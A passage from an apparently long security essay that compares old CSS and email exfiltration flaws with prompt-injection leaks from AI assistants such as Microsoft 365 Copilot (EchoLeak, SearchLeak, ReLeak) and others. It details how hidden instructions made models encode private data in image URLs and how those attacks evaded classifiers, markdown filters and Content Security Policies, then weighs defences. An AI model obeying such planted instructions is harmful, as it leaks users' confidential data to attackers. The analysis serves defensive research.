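| EFAIL (2018) | The same, in a program that can read what the attacker cannot |
| Untrusted CSS in webmail (2026 research on a much older practice) | An outsider can influence the formatting: the service accepts it from anyone |

The Internet Explorer flaw arose because browsers let one site apply another site's stylesheet and did not check strictly that the file was a stylesheet. Browsers skip any CSS they cannot parse, so a browser that read an ordinary web page as a stylesheet would discard most of the page and apply any fragment that was valid CSS. An attacker could plant such a fragment in a page that only the victim could see, such as a webmail inbox, and then get the victim to visit a site that loaded the page as a stylesheet. The fragment opened a value without closing it, so the browser treated the private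 text that followed as part of the value, which the attacker's site could then obtain.

The rules of CSS would usually have stopped the theft at a quotation mark or a line break, but Internet Explorer ignored both limits. A Japanese blog described the flaw in 2008, yet in 2010 a fully updated Internet Explorer 8 was still vulnerable after the other main browsers had been fixed. A researcher had working demonstrations that stole a webmail account's anti-forgery token.

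This CSS flaw resembles a chatbot leak more than a selector attack does, because the private text itself moves into the value. It also resembles indirect prompt injection, since the browser wrongly processed part of a page as instructions. Browser makers could fix this by making browsers stricter about which files they accept as stylesheets. The makers of language models have no equivalent fix, because a model receives instructions and data in the same form.

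Zalewski's notes describe a simpler way to copy page text. The attacker adds an image tag to a page and leaves out the quotation mark that should end the image's address. The browser then treats everything up to the next matching mark as part of the address. If that text includes a hidden token, the browser sends it to the attacker's server when it requests the image.

The attacker does not have to guess anything, and one request is enough. But the token has to come after the injected tag, and Zalewski put the odds of that at 50 per cent if the positions were random. The real odds would often be better, because sites tend to repeat the same secret or the same programming error on a page. The page also has to contain a suitable quotation mark.

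Attacks that use an unclosed tag and the 2023 attacks on ChatGPT and Bing Chat both end by loading an ordinary image from an address that contains the stolen data. The main difference is that an unclosed tag takes whatever text comes next, while a model can pick out the part the attacker wants.

EFAIL comes closer still. It is the name of a set of attacks on OpenPGP and S/MIME, two standards for encrypting emails so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The attacker already has a copy of an encrypted email, perhaps from a hacked mail server, but cannot decrypt it. EFAIL, the researchers' website, describes a direct version that worked in Apple Mail, iOS Mail and Mozilla Thunderbird:

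1. The attacker sends the victim a new email in three parts. The first part opens an image's address and leaves it unfinished, the middle part is the stolen encrypted message, and the last part finishes the address.
2. The victim's mail program decrypts the middle part, since it has the key, and joins all three into one page.
3. The program requests the image, and the address it sends contains the decrypted message.

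A more complicated version altered the encrypted text so that the message contained an image tag after decryption. The researchers extracted up to 500 S/MIME messages this way with one email, while against OpenPGP the method worked in about one attempt in three. *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) found that 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs tested and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs could leak data, although the Efail website gives 25 for S/MIME. A blog post from June 2018, *Efail: HTML Mails have no Security Concept and are to blame*, pointed out that the direct version did not need any weakness in the encryption.

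EFAIL is a good match for chatbot leaks because the mail program can read something the attacker cannot, and displaying the result sends it to the attacker. A chatbot with access to the user's files is in much the same position, whereas a browser applying selectors only tests what a page already contains. EFAIL also reaches a conclusion close to the one argued here, advising users to turn off HTML display in email as a short-term measure and saying that standards would need to change in the long run. It describes the first fixes from mail program makers as specific hotfixes, and other people soon published ways around the ones for Thunderbird and Apple Mail.

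EFAIL was widely covered in May 2018, including in *Wired*, *Forbes* and *The Atlantic*. A developer adding images to a chatbot in 2022 would have found a better warning in EFAIL than in any work on attribute selectors. The warning was imperfect because the attacker first needed a copy of the encrypted email, and the mail program always followed the markup.

The webmail research appeared too late for anyone to learn from it in 2023, but the problem it examines is decades old. A webmail service displays HTML and CSS from strangers inside the user's own mail page, close to buttons the user trusts. An attacker must find a programming error or a careless stylesheet policy before using attribute selectors on an ordinary site. A webmail attacker needs neither, because anyone who knows the user's address can send formatted text. Strangers can just as easily get text into a chatbot that reads emails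 and web pages.

Heyes found ways past the sanitizers of several large webmail services, mostly by exploiting differences between what the sanitizer accepted as safe and what the browser then displayed. Heyes mainly recommends isolating each message in a restricted frame, so that its styles cannot affect the rest of the page. A webmail service can do this because it can identify exactly which part of the page came from an outsider. In a chatbot's answer, the outsider's influence and the user's request produce a single piece of text, so a company that distrusts outsiders' formatting has to distrust the formatting of the whole answer.

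## What changes when the chatbot's maker controls the display

A website owner cannot change how browsers apply CSS, so they can only block hostile stylesheets, clean them before use, or restrict where the page may send requests.

A company that runs a chatbot has more control because its own software prepares the model's answer for the browser and can leave out anything the company does not want shown, including all images. The company still depends on a browser to draw the page, but it does not need the browser's makers to change anything.

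Some site owners are in a similar position to a chatbot's maker. Wikimedia, for example, can clean its users' CSS before use because they enter it into Wikimedia's own wiki software. But when a site links to a stylesheet on another company's server, the visitor's browser fetches the file directly and the site never handles its text. When a chatbot's maker displays answers in its own interface, they always pass through software the maker chose.

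### Fixes that need nobody else's agreement

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported three attacks that could make it leak data through an image that Microsoft's own services helped to deliver: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. ReLeak also included two other routes for leaking data. Microsoft fixed all of them on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

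GitHub could simply stop displaying images in Copilot Chat. Fixing stylesheet leaks took far more negotiation. Chrome's security staff were discussing the danger of attribute text in addresses in 2020, and browser makers were still building the remedy in 2026.

Microsoft's fixes were not especially fast, even though it controlled the display. It took about four months to fix EchoLeak and 12 to 16 weeks to fix the image leak in ReLeak. Microsoft did not need anyone's permission, but it still had to find a fix that kept a complicated product working.

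Customers also lose some control. A site owner who hears about a dangerous stylesheet can remove it the same day, but a business that uses Copilot cannot change how Copilot displays answers. Ravia (2025) wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

Customers also cannot easily judge the repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak as a case study and lists what outside investigators would need to assess Microsoft's patch, including documentation of Copilot's defences against prompt injection and a log of changes to them. Without such records, outsiders learn how thorough a repair was mainly when someone bypasses it.

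### EchoLeak and text that looks like the company's own

Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions to someone whose employer used Copilot, and the victim did not have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, and the model followed the hidden instructions. The model picked out sensitive information from its context and put it in the address of an image, which the victim's browser then requested.

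The attacker could not know what the victim would ask, so Aim Labs sent a long email covering several subjects that employees often ask about, such as leave and training for new staff. In its demonstration, this made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this. Copilot had four safeguards that bore on the attack, and Aim Labs got past all of them:

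| Safeguard | What it was for | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | Keeping hostile text away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter that removes outside links and images from answers | Keeping data-bearing addresses off the screen | Markdown offers several ways to write a link or image, and the filter did not recognise all of them |
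| A Content Security Policy | Stopping the browser from loading images from unknown hosts | The image's address led to a Microsoft Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server |
| References to the documents behind an answer | Letting the user see where the information came from | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

Samoilenko and Rehberger extracted data from live versions of ChatGPT and Bing Chat two years before the EchoLeak attack, so *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) goes too far in calling it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in production. Willison (2025) called the attack an "extended variant" of those already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what data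 could leave, while EchoLeak did neither.

Reddy and Gujral worked entirely from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so their analysis of why the safeguards failed is useful but does not independently confirm Aim Labs' account of how they failed.

The email filter and the link filter were both meant to detect an attacker's contribution, the first before the model read it and the second after. Detecting it afterwards is hard because the answer arrives as a single text from Microsoft's own service, and the renderer cannot distinguish an image prompted by an outsider's email from one the user asked for.

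The company has somewhat more information than the renderer, because it can record which emails and files the model read before answering. Ravia proposes using this information. Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the organisation made the model search the organisation's internal information.

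This describes the attack well but is difficult to enforce as a rule. Suppose a customer emails to ask for a quotation, and an employee tells Copilot to draft a reply using the company's price list. An outside email has again led the model to use internal data, but this time the employee wants it to. The difference is the user's consent, which a short, vague request may imply. Reddy and Gujral suggest a stricter separation, in which Copilot would answer from internal sources unless the user explicitly asked for external ones. They accept that this could make Copilot ignore some relevant information.

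A rule that the display must refuse all images from outside addresses avoids this problem because it applies regardless of anybody's intentions. Microsoft had such a rule, but the attack succeeded because the rule had gaps. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft later began to strip embedded images from the outside content that Copilot reads, along with links written in the form its filter had missed.

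### SearchLeak and answers displayed before they are finished

Language models produce text a piece at a time, and a long answer can take many seconds. Most chatbots stream the answer, displaying each piece as it arrives so that the user can start reading at once. The browser may therefore be drawing the beginning of an answer while the model is still generating the end.

If the browser displays an answer as it streams, a safeguard applied only to the complete answer is too late. In June 2026 Taler, a researcher at the security company Varonis, showed how this affected Copilot's search service for businesses. Microsoft knew that a model's answer could contain dangerous HTML, so its software marked the output as code, which a browser displays as plain text. But it did this only after Copilot had finished generating. While the answer was still streaming, the browser processed an image tag and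 requested the image, which sent the data out before the safeguard turned the tag into harmless text.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. The safeguard worked as designed, but the attack succeeded because the image loaded before the safeguard acted.

Ordinary websites seldom face this problem in the same form, because a site normally has a stranger's whole comment before it shows any of it to other visitors, so its sanitizer can examine the finished text. With a streamed answer, the software has to check text that is still changing. An image tag may arrive in two pieces, neither of which looks like an image alone. Taler advises companies to sanitize the text when they render it, not afterwards. The software therefore has to check each new version of the answer before the browser processes it, and hold back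 any incomplete tag. This inconveniences the user very little, since the words can keep appearing while the software withholds an unfinished image.

SearchLeak also differed from EchoLeak in how the instructions reached Copilot. Copilot's search page accepted questions through its URL and treated any text supplied there as a prompt. The attacker put instructions in the URL and sent the link to the victim, who only had to click it once to start the search. Filters that judge links by their domain were unlikely to stop it, because the link led to a Microsoft domain.

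The instructions entered through the channel meant for the user. Nothing marked them as coming from somebody else, so even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's requests from text in emails might have followed them. This strengthens the case for guarding the display separately.

The model searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image's address. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put one-time security codes in them. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these codes often remain valid for several minutes. The attack could also reach calendar entries, meeting notes and any files that Copilot had indexed and the victim was allowed to see.

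### Teams and Bing as go-betweens

In both attacks, the model wrote an address that Copilot's Content Security Policy permitted. The policy prevented the browser from contacting an unknown server directly, but some Microsoft services fetch outside addresses as part of their normal function. If the policy allows the browser to contact such a service, and the service will fetch any address it receives, the data can reach an outsider through that service.

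Aim Labs first tried SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and building internal websites. Customers' sites all have addresses under sharepoint.com, and Copilot's policy permitted images from all of them, including any site an attacker set up as a customer. The researchers found that an attacker could make such a site fetch an outside address, but only if the victim was signed in to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to the site. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation.

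SearchLeak used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which lets people search with a picture and will fetch that picture from a web address. Taler put the stolen title into the picture's address. The browser contacted Bing, as the page's policy allowed, and Bing's server then requested the supposed picture from the attacker. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request on the attacker's behalf. The browser cannot apply the page's policy to the second request because Bing's server sends it.

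The list of sources that Copilot's Content Security Policy allowed, which Ravia published in 2025, contains 29 different entries, and 11 of them cover every subdomain of the domain they name. The names of some entries suggest that they supplied icons for the Copilot interface. A Content Security Policy applies to a whole page, so an image in an answer could load from any host that the interface needed for its own images. Microsoft could not empty the list without losing those images, though its software could still have removed images from the answers.

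Bing was already on the 2025 list. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, and a year later Taler found that Copilot's search page also permitted Bing. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to take data from Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, which was renamed after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security.

One of ReLeak's three chains leaked data through an image, using Bing. Like EchoLeak, it began with an email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim next made an ordinary request to Copilot, the model wrote confidential information into an image's address. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's servers passed the data on. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, notes that the attack resembles SearchLeak, but that SearchLeak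 required at least one click. ReLeak's other two chains did not use the display. One sent data out through links in documents that Copilot had saved, and the other through code that Copilot ran.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed the image leak last, on 15 November (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). SearchLeak had already been fixed when it was made public on 15 June, but that fix evidently had not closed every route through Bing. Taler had described SearchLeak as a chain in which every step was necessary, so blocking any one step would have stopped that attack but left the others available for a new one.

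| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak's image leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Clicked a link | Asked Copilot an ordinary question |
| Service that passed on the request | Teams | Bing | Bing |
| Fixed | May 2025 | By 15 June 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| Made public | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

A company with one small product could probably list every service its display is allowed to contact and check what each one fetches. Microsoft has far more to check, and the features that caused trouble are useful. Teams shows content from other sites, and Bing is supposed to fetch pictures from anywhere. Each feature becomes a flaw only when Microsoft treats the service as a safe destination for a page containing private data. The people who maintain Bing's picture search may have had no reason to think about Copilot. The same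 difficulty has appeared on a much smaller scale at Anthropic, whose own service was one of the few destinations Claude Cowork could contact.

Finding these routes is also becoming easier. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Microsoft can use the same method on its own products, but any route it misses is enough for an attacker.

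Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It has an interest in saying this because it sells protection for AI systems. But the dates support at least a limited version of the claim, since researchers got data out of Copilot three times in under two years, each time using an image and a trusted Microsoft service.

### Severity ratings and known exploitation

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual measure of a software flaw's severity and runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3, or critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records a score of 7.5, or high, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect that an attacker needed no special access and no action by the user.

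Microsoft also rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but its CVSS score was a medium 6.5. The Next Web attributes the lower score to the single click the attack required. Needing a click does make an attack harder, but this link led to a genuine Microsoft page. The score is a poor guide to how much a successful attacker could have taken, because one click exposed anything in the organisation that the victim could search. For ReLeak's image leak, Antipov could not confirm a public score at the time of disclosure.

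No one has reported a theft by any of these routes. Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers, and Microsoft told the press it had no evidence that anyone had used SearchLeak maliciously. On ReLeak, AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports only the researchers' statement that they knew of no real attacks.

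Microsoft's assurances deserve some weight because the stolen data would have passed through Teams or Bing, where the company could find traces much more easily than a website owner can after a stylesheet leak. But its customers cannot repeat the search, because from inside their networks the victim's computer appears to have contacted only Microsoft. Varonis recommended that businesses watch for unusual requests to Bing's image service, but these would be hard to spot among the ordinary ones.

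### HuggingChat and models from other companies

Copilot's display came from Microsoft, but Ravia identifies the model behind it in 2025 as OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft issued the advisory and the fix for EchoLeak, which seems right, since Microsoft had chosen what Copilot could read and how it displayed the result.

HuggingChat separates the two roles further. Its maker, Hugging Face, is best known for hosting other organisations' AI models, and HuggingChat users can talk to a variety of them. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes a rendered-markdown leak in the application. Hidden instructions in material that a user had added to the conversation could lead a model to leak other data from the same conversation when the answer appeared, without the user clicking on anything the attacker sent.

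PromptArmor, the security company behind the Claude Cowork report, says it reported the issue to Hugging Face on 1 December 2025 and went public because the security team had not replied. Its article includes no statement from Hugging Face and mentions no fix. The team may not have replied because the message never reached the right person, as happened with another PromptArmor report at about the same time.

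The maker of the model could share the blame, since a model that ignored the hidden instructions would have leaked nothing. But an organisation that publishes a model for anyone to use cannot know which programs will display its output, or whether they will load images. It can train the model to resist hidden instructions, but this only makes a leak less likely. The user chose to add the outside material, but could not have seen the instructions in it.

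Hugging Face is the only party that can stop the leak for every model at once. PromptArmor recommended that HuggingChat either require the user to approve an outside image's full address before loading it or adopt a strong Content Security Policy. Both changes are to the display, so they would work equally well with future models. Hugging Face also has no obvious equivalent of Teams and Bing to accommodate, so it should find a short list of permitted hosts easier to maintain than Microsoft does.

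### An answer displayed a second time

Many businesses build applications on OpenAI's models. The business sends its customers' questions to OpenAI and decides how to display the answers. It may show them as plain text, remove images, or use a second model to block anything suspicious. OpenAI can also keep a record of the exchange, which the business's developers can read later on OpenAI's website.

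PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* reported that OpenAI's log viewer formatted stored answers as markdown and loaded the images in them. Data could therefore leak when a developer opened the log, even if the application had handled the dangerous answer correctly. A working safeguard could increase this risk, because developers are especially likely to look at the answers it flags. PromptArmor found the same weakness in several of OpenAI's tools for building and testing applications.

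To show what could be lost, PromptArmor built a mock application like those banks use to check new customers' identities. These applications handle passport details and financial records alongside material from the internet. A leak would expose the details of the bank's customer, who might never have heard of OpenAI's log viewer and could do nothing about it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that receives and sorts flaw reports for other companies. After four follow-ups, Bugcrowd's reviewers closed the report on 4 December as "Not applicable", and PromptArmor published an article about the flaw. According to a later update from PromptArmor, OpenAI said its own staff had not seen the original report. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after reading the article. In the last entry in PromptArmor's timeline, dated 22 January 2026, OpenAI reopened the report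 and indicated that a fix was under way.

PromptArmor was fairly forgiving about the delay, noting that reports of prompt injection are hard to fit into the usual categories of software flaw. That may be true of the injection, but the second half of this leak is a much more familiar flaw, in which a website loads an image from an address that an untrusted source has influenced. Reviewers who looked only at the model's behaviour could easily have missed a fault in the page that displayed its answer.

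The business is responsible for its own application, and in PromptArmor's example it had met that responsibility. It chose what private data to send to OpenAI, but it could not change how OpenAI's website showed the record. OpenAI controlled the viewer and was the only one who could fix it. The CSS Working Group had left the risk of a hostile stylesheet with the site that loads it. Similar reasoning would leave the risk of a model's answer with whoever displays it, each time they display it.

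An answer stored as text stays dangerous as long as somebody might open it in a program that loads images. A company may own several such programs, including a web page, a phone app, a log viewer and a testing tool, and different teams may have written them. Controlling the display helps only if the company protects all of them. OpenAI's first protection for ChatGPT, for instance, covered the web version but not the iPhone app.

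## Which defences carry over to chatbots

Chatbot makers can use most of the defences that website owners used against stylesheet leaks, along with a few that apply only to chatbots. With each defence, the user loses something, usually pictures, working links or time spent answering warnings.

### Removing images and markup before display

A site that lets users style their own pages cannot remove all CSS. Its sanitizer has to separate harmless rules from harmful ones, and its developers have to recheck it whenever CSS gains a feature, as PortSwigger's inline-style leak of 2025 showed.

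A chatbot's answer needs much less markup, so its maker can block a whole kind of element without judging each case. Google does this with outside images in its assistant, Gemini. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists markdown sanitizing and the removal of suspicious web addresses among Gemini's defences. The security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that the sanitizer finds the addresses of outside images and "will not render them", so the image leak in EchoLeak would not work in Gemini.

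Even a simple rule can have gaps. Reddy and Gujral note in their study of EchoLeak that Microsoft's filter in Copilot missed one way of writing a markdown link. Filtering after converting the markdown to HTML is safer, because by then every way of writing an image has become the same `img` element. The software also has to finish filtering before the browser draws anything, which Microsoft's software did not do in SearchLeak.

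Links are harder to deal with, because an assistant that searches the web is much less useful if users cannot open its sources. Researchers at the security company Tenable found that Gemini sent the links in its answers through a google.com address and cut off suspicious output.

Microsoft (2025) gives a similar account of its own products. After Johann Rehberger reported a leak through markdown images, Microsoft blocked that route, looked for variants and blocked "certain untrusted links". But Checkmarx reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing a zero-click leak in Copilot Chat because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own account, in which a prompt injection is a vulnerability if it has a security impact, such as data theft.

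Cleaning the displayed answer does not block an assistant's other ways of reaching the internet. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a leak of users' saved information and location through the tool Gemini used to open web pages. The protections against image leaks did not cover that tool. Google has since fixed the flaw.

Removing outside images takes little away from users. The assistant can still describe a picture or link to it, and its developer can still display images from its own servers.

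### Lists of permitted hosts

A Content Security Policy has the browser check where each request is going, so it does not depend on recognising dangerous markup. It blocks the requests that stylesheet leaks typically send data out through, and in a chatbot it blocks images from an attacker's own server.

It was never clear how far site owners could rely on Content Security Policy (CSP) to stop data from leaving a page. *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) described "an unsettling discord" among security experts over whether CSP was meant to do this at all. The Mozilla researchers who first proposed CSP had promised that a visitor's information would go only to the site and hosts the site authorised. The later specification mentioned the subject once, without explaining what protection CSP gave. On the W3C mailing list, one expert wrote that blocking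 every route was "not even worth trying", while another answered that "speedbumps are not useless".

The disagreement had practical consequences because other researchers had built security tools on the assumption that CSP confined data to a page. Van Acker had helped to build one of these tools.

Van Acker and his co-authors tested the assumption on prefetching. Before contacting a host, a browser must look up the host's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), which can take a fifth of a second or more. To save time, browsers look up some names, and even download some files, before the user asks for them. These early requests can reach an outsider's servers, and the CSP standard hardly addressed them.

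The researchers generated a test page for each combination of settings and gave each page a unique identifier to leak. They loaded the pages in twelve popular desktop and mobile browsers under a very strict policy, then checked whether the identifiers reached their own servers. All twelve browsers leaked information, though some did so only under certain conditions.

Three of the browsers did not support CSP, so their failure is not evidence of how well CSP works. To take a visitor's private data, the attacker had to run a script on the page. An attacker who could add only a link or some HTML learned when and from where someone had visited. The browsers are more than ten years old, so the results do not show which of these leaks still exist. Still, they show that a policy restricts only the kinds of request its designers covered, and that browser makers may add new kinds to make pages load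 faster.

A CSP also does not stop users from following links. Van Acker and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that even the strictest policy could not prevent leaks through links. This gap matters more for chatbots than for stylesheet leaks, which rarely need a click. GitHub's policy blocked outside images in Copilot Chat, but the researcher who attacked it could still get private code out if the victim clicked a link.

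The user loses only images from hosts not on the allowlist. The company has the harder job of keeping the list short and making sure that nothing on it forwards data elsewhere. Microsoft failed to do this in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak.

### ForcedLeak and an expired domain

A list of permitted hosts also goes out of date. In 2025 Noma Security found that a domain trusted by Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, had expired, so anyone could have registered it. Noma used the domain in ForcedLeak, its attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant that began with a sales enquiry form. The theft had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data would have appeared to be going to a trusted address, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

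The browser enforced the Content Security Policy (CSP) correctly. A CSP identifies a host by name, so a listed domain stays allowed after its owner changes. Someone has to notice when a listed domain is about to expire and either renew it or remove it from the list.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce recovered the expired domain and changed its software to stop Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones. Salesforce's own services now enforce this list, so the protection no longer depends only on the browser. Recovering the domain was still necessary, because a second check would not have stopped ForcedLeak if its list had also included that domain.

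From 8 September 2025, administrators at Salesforce's customers had to list every outside domain their AI agents needed or risk disruption to the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. A newer product, Agentforce Coworker, also removes web addresses by default, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add each outside source, such as Google Drive, before they can finish bringing in its data.

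A business that knows which sites its staff need can maintain an allowlist. This would suit a general chatbot badly, because nobody can list in advance every site its users may want. The entries also need regular checking, and an administrator at a small firm may do this no better than Salesforce did.

### Image proxies and CamoLeak

An image proxy fetches outside pictures for the user, so the picture's host receives the proxy's IP address instead of the user's. This gives some protection against tracking, but it does not by itself protect data in the picture's URL, because the proxy usually has to request that URL, which sends whatever it contains to the host.

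GitHub's proxy, Camo, deals with this by fetching only addresses that GitHub has signed. When someone adds an outside image to a README, the introductory page of a code project, GitHub replaces the image's address with a signed one that leads to Camo. Copilot Chat could not sign addresses itself, but in CamoLeak the researcher got it to choose among addresses that GitHub had already signed.

A valid signature proved only that GitHub had processed an address, not why the address was in an answer. A signing proxy would be equally weak against CSS attribute-selector attacks, which can use addresses written in advance.

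Legit Security rated the flaw in GitHub's chatbot 9.6 out of 10. GitHub fixed it by switching images off in the chat. Users lost little, since programmers can discuss code without pictures, and the fix was easier to verify than a more elaborate proxy. The same fix would suit READMEs less well, because they often need pictures and no language model decides which ones to show.

### Checking whether an address was already public

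OpenAI wanted ChatGPT and its agents to open pages all over the web, so a short list of permitted sites was impractical. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) gives two objections to such lists. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted site can end up at an attacker's site. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

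OpenAI instead checks the exact address. It keeps an index of public web addresses found by a crawler, a program that explores the web much like a search engine. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically opens a page or loads an image, the software looks for the address in the index. If the address isn't there, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

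ChatGPT can open a newspaper article at a public address because the crawler has already found that address. If hidden instructions make the model add a client's tax number to the end, the crawler has almost certainly never found the resulting address, even though the newspaper's domain is genuine. The check therefore catches most data-bearing addresses without having to recognise the data in them or judge whether the site is reputable. It works only because the crawler doesn't collect addresses from conversations. If it did, an address containing leaked data could later count as public.

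The closest CSS equivalent to OpenAI's URL check is the rule against using `attr()` text in URLs. Both stop software from building a URL out of private text. A browser can mark the text when it reads the attribute and then track it, but a language model may summarise or rephrase what it reads, so OpenAI checks the finished URL instead.

An attacker may still be able to learn something from the model's choice among addresses that are already public. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, and that leaking small amounts of information "still seems straightforward". To limit such leaks, Rehberger suggested that the agent could refuse to open the same address twice in one session, or the software could reuse a saved copy so that the site receives no second request. Either would make long secrets harder to steal, though a short one might still leak.

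The check also protects only the parts of a product that use it. OpenAI's earlier version was missing from some of its apps, and Rehberger warned that developers inside the company might not know about the new one. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address the user enters as safe for the rest of the session. That is less reasonable when the user has pasted text from elsewhere and may not know what it contains.

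OpenAI does not claim that the check makes a page's content trustworthy. An indexed page can still mislead the user or contain hidden instructions. The check also inconveniences the user when a genuine address is missing from the index, as a page published an hour ago might be. A small company would struggle to copy the method, because it requires an index of much of the public web.

### Warnings before a click

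When ChatGPT cannot verify a link, it can display a warning that the link may share information from the conversation with another site. The warning shows the address, which the user can copy or open anyway.

A warning like this would have been useless against most stylesheet leaks, because an ordinary page may load dozens of images, fonts and scripts, and few visitors could tell which requests were suspicious. A chatbot's answer usually has only a few links, and the user knows what the conversation was about, so they could at least judge whether a link is suspicious.

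Users warned about a link may still find it hard to judge, because many legitimate web addresses contain long strings of letters and numbers, and encoded private data can look like one of them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes a more helpful warning. When OpenAI's software detects that an agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation, it may show the user that information and ask for confirmation. A user can recognise their own home address in such a warning even if they would have missed it encoded in a link. In other cases the software blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

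Other companies ask users to confirm before an assistant acts. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company began in August 2025 to require confirmation before Agentforce cancelled an order, reset a password or took several other standard actions, and told customers to expect more such requests. Microsoft gives the example of Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft accepts that these steps make its products less convenient.

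The more warnings users see, the easier each one is to ignore. OpenAI uses this as an argument against strict site lists, but it also applies to OpenAI's own warnings, and neither of its two posts gives figures for how often users heed them. Warnings are therefore best kept for the few requests that other defences cannot clear or block. They still help, because data that would have leaked without any action now leaks only if the user mistakenly approves the request. They help less when the answer around the link is convincing.

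### Training models to ignore injected instructions

A model can be trained to ignore instructions that did not come from its user. If the training works, private data never gets into the address of an image or link. None of the work on CSS offers an equivalent, because a browser cannot be trained to ignore a stylesheet's instructions.

In August 2026, Rahman and Kim measured how well six models resisted instructions planted in web pages (*The Framing Gap*, 2026). They gave each model a made-up secret, told it to share the secret only with one trusted host, and asked it to summarise a web page. The model could reply or use a tool that appeared to send data to another computer but only recorded the attempt. Each trial used a clean page and a matching page with planted instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the model kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the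 other.

The researchers first tried ten kinds of attack, most of which asked for the secret openly. They then reworded one of these so that sending the secret looked like a routine part of the task.

| Model | Success of openly worded attacks | Success of reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
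| Gemma 2 (9B) | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 26% | 27.5% |

Two of the reworded attacks worked on GPT-4o every time, although it looks safe in the first column. When Rahman and Kim paraphrased one of those two in five ways, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged 52 per cent. They estimated that an attacker who tried three of the paraphrases would have about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. New disguises were much harder to invent. They wrote 13 from scratch, and none worked in 130 attempts.

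The instruction to keep the secret made little difference. The reworded attacks succeeded on GPT-4o in 31.9 per cent of trials with it and 38.1 per cent without it, and the openly worded attacks still failed when it was removed. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the planted text as part of its task, and that the attacks had not overcome a refusal. A broader instruction not to pass on the secret "in any form" stopped the reworded attacks in all 120 trials. But when the instruction named the forbidden actions and left out that phrase, the attacks succeeded in 48.8 per cent of trials.

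They also compared several defences on one small model, Llama 3.1, using the reworded attacks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Giving the model the web page in a separate input marked as untrusted | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions | 32.5% |
| An allowlist of destinations | 0% |
| Dividing the work between two parts, so that the part that reads the page never holds the secret | 0% |

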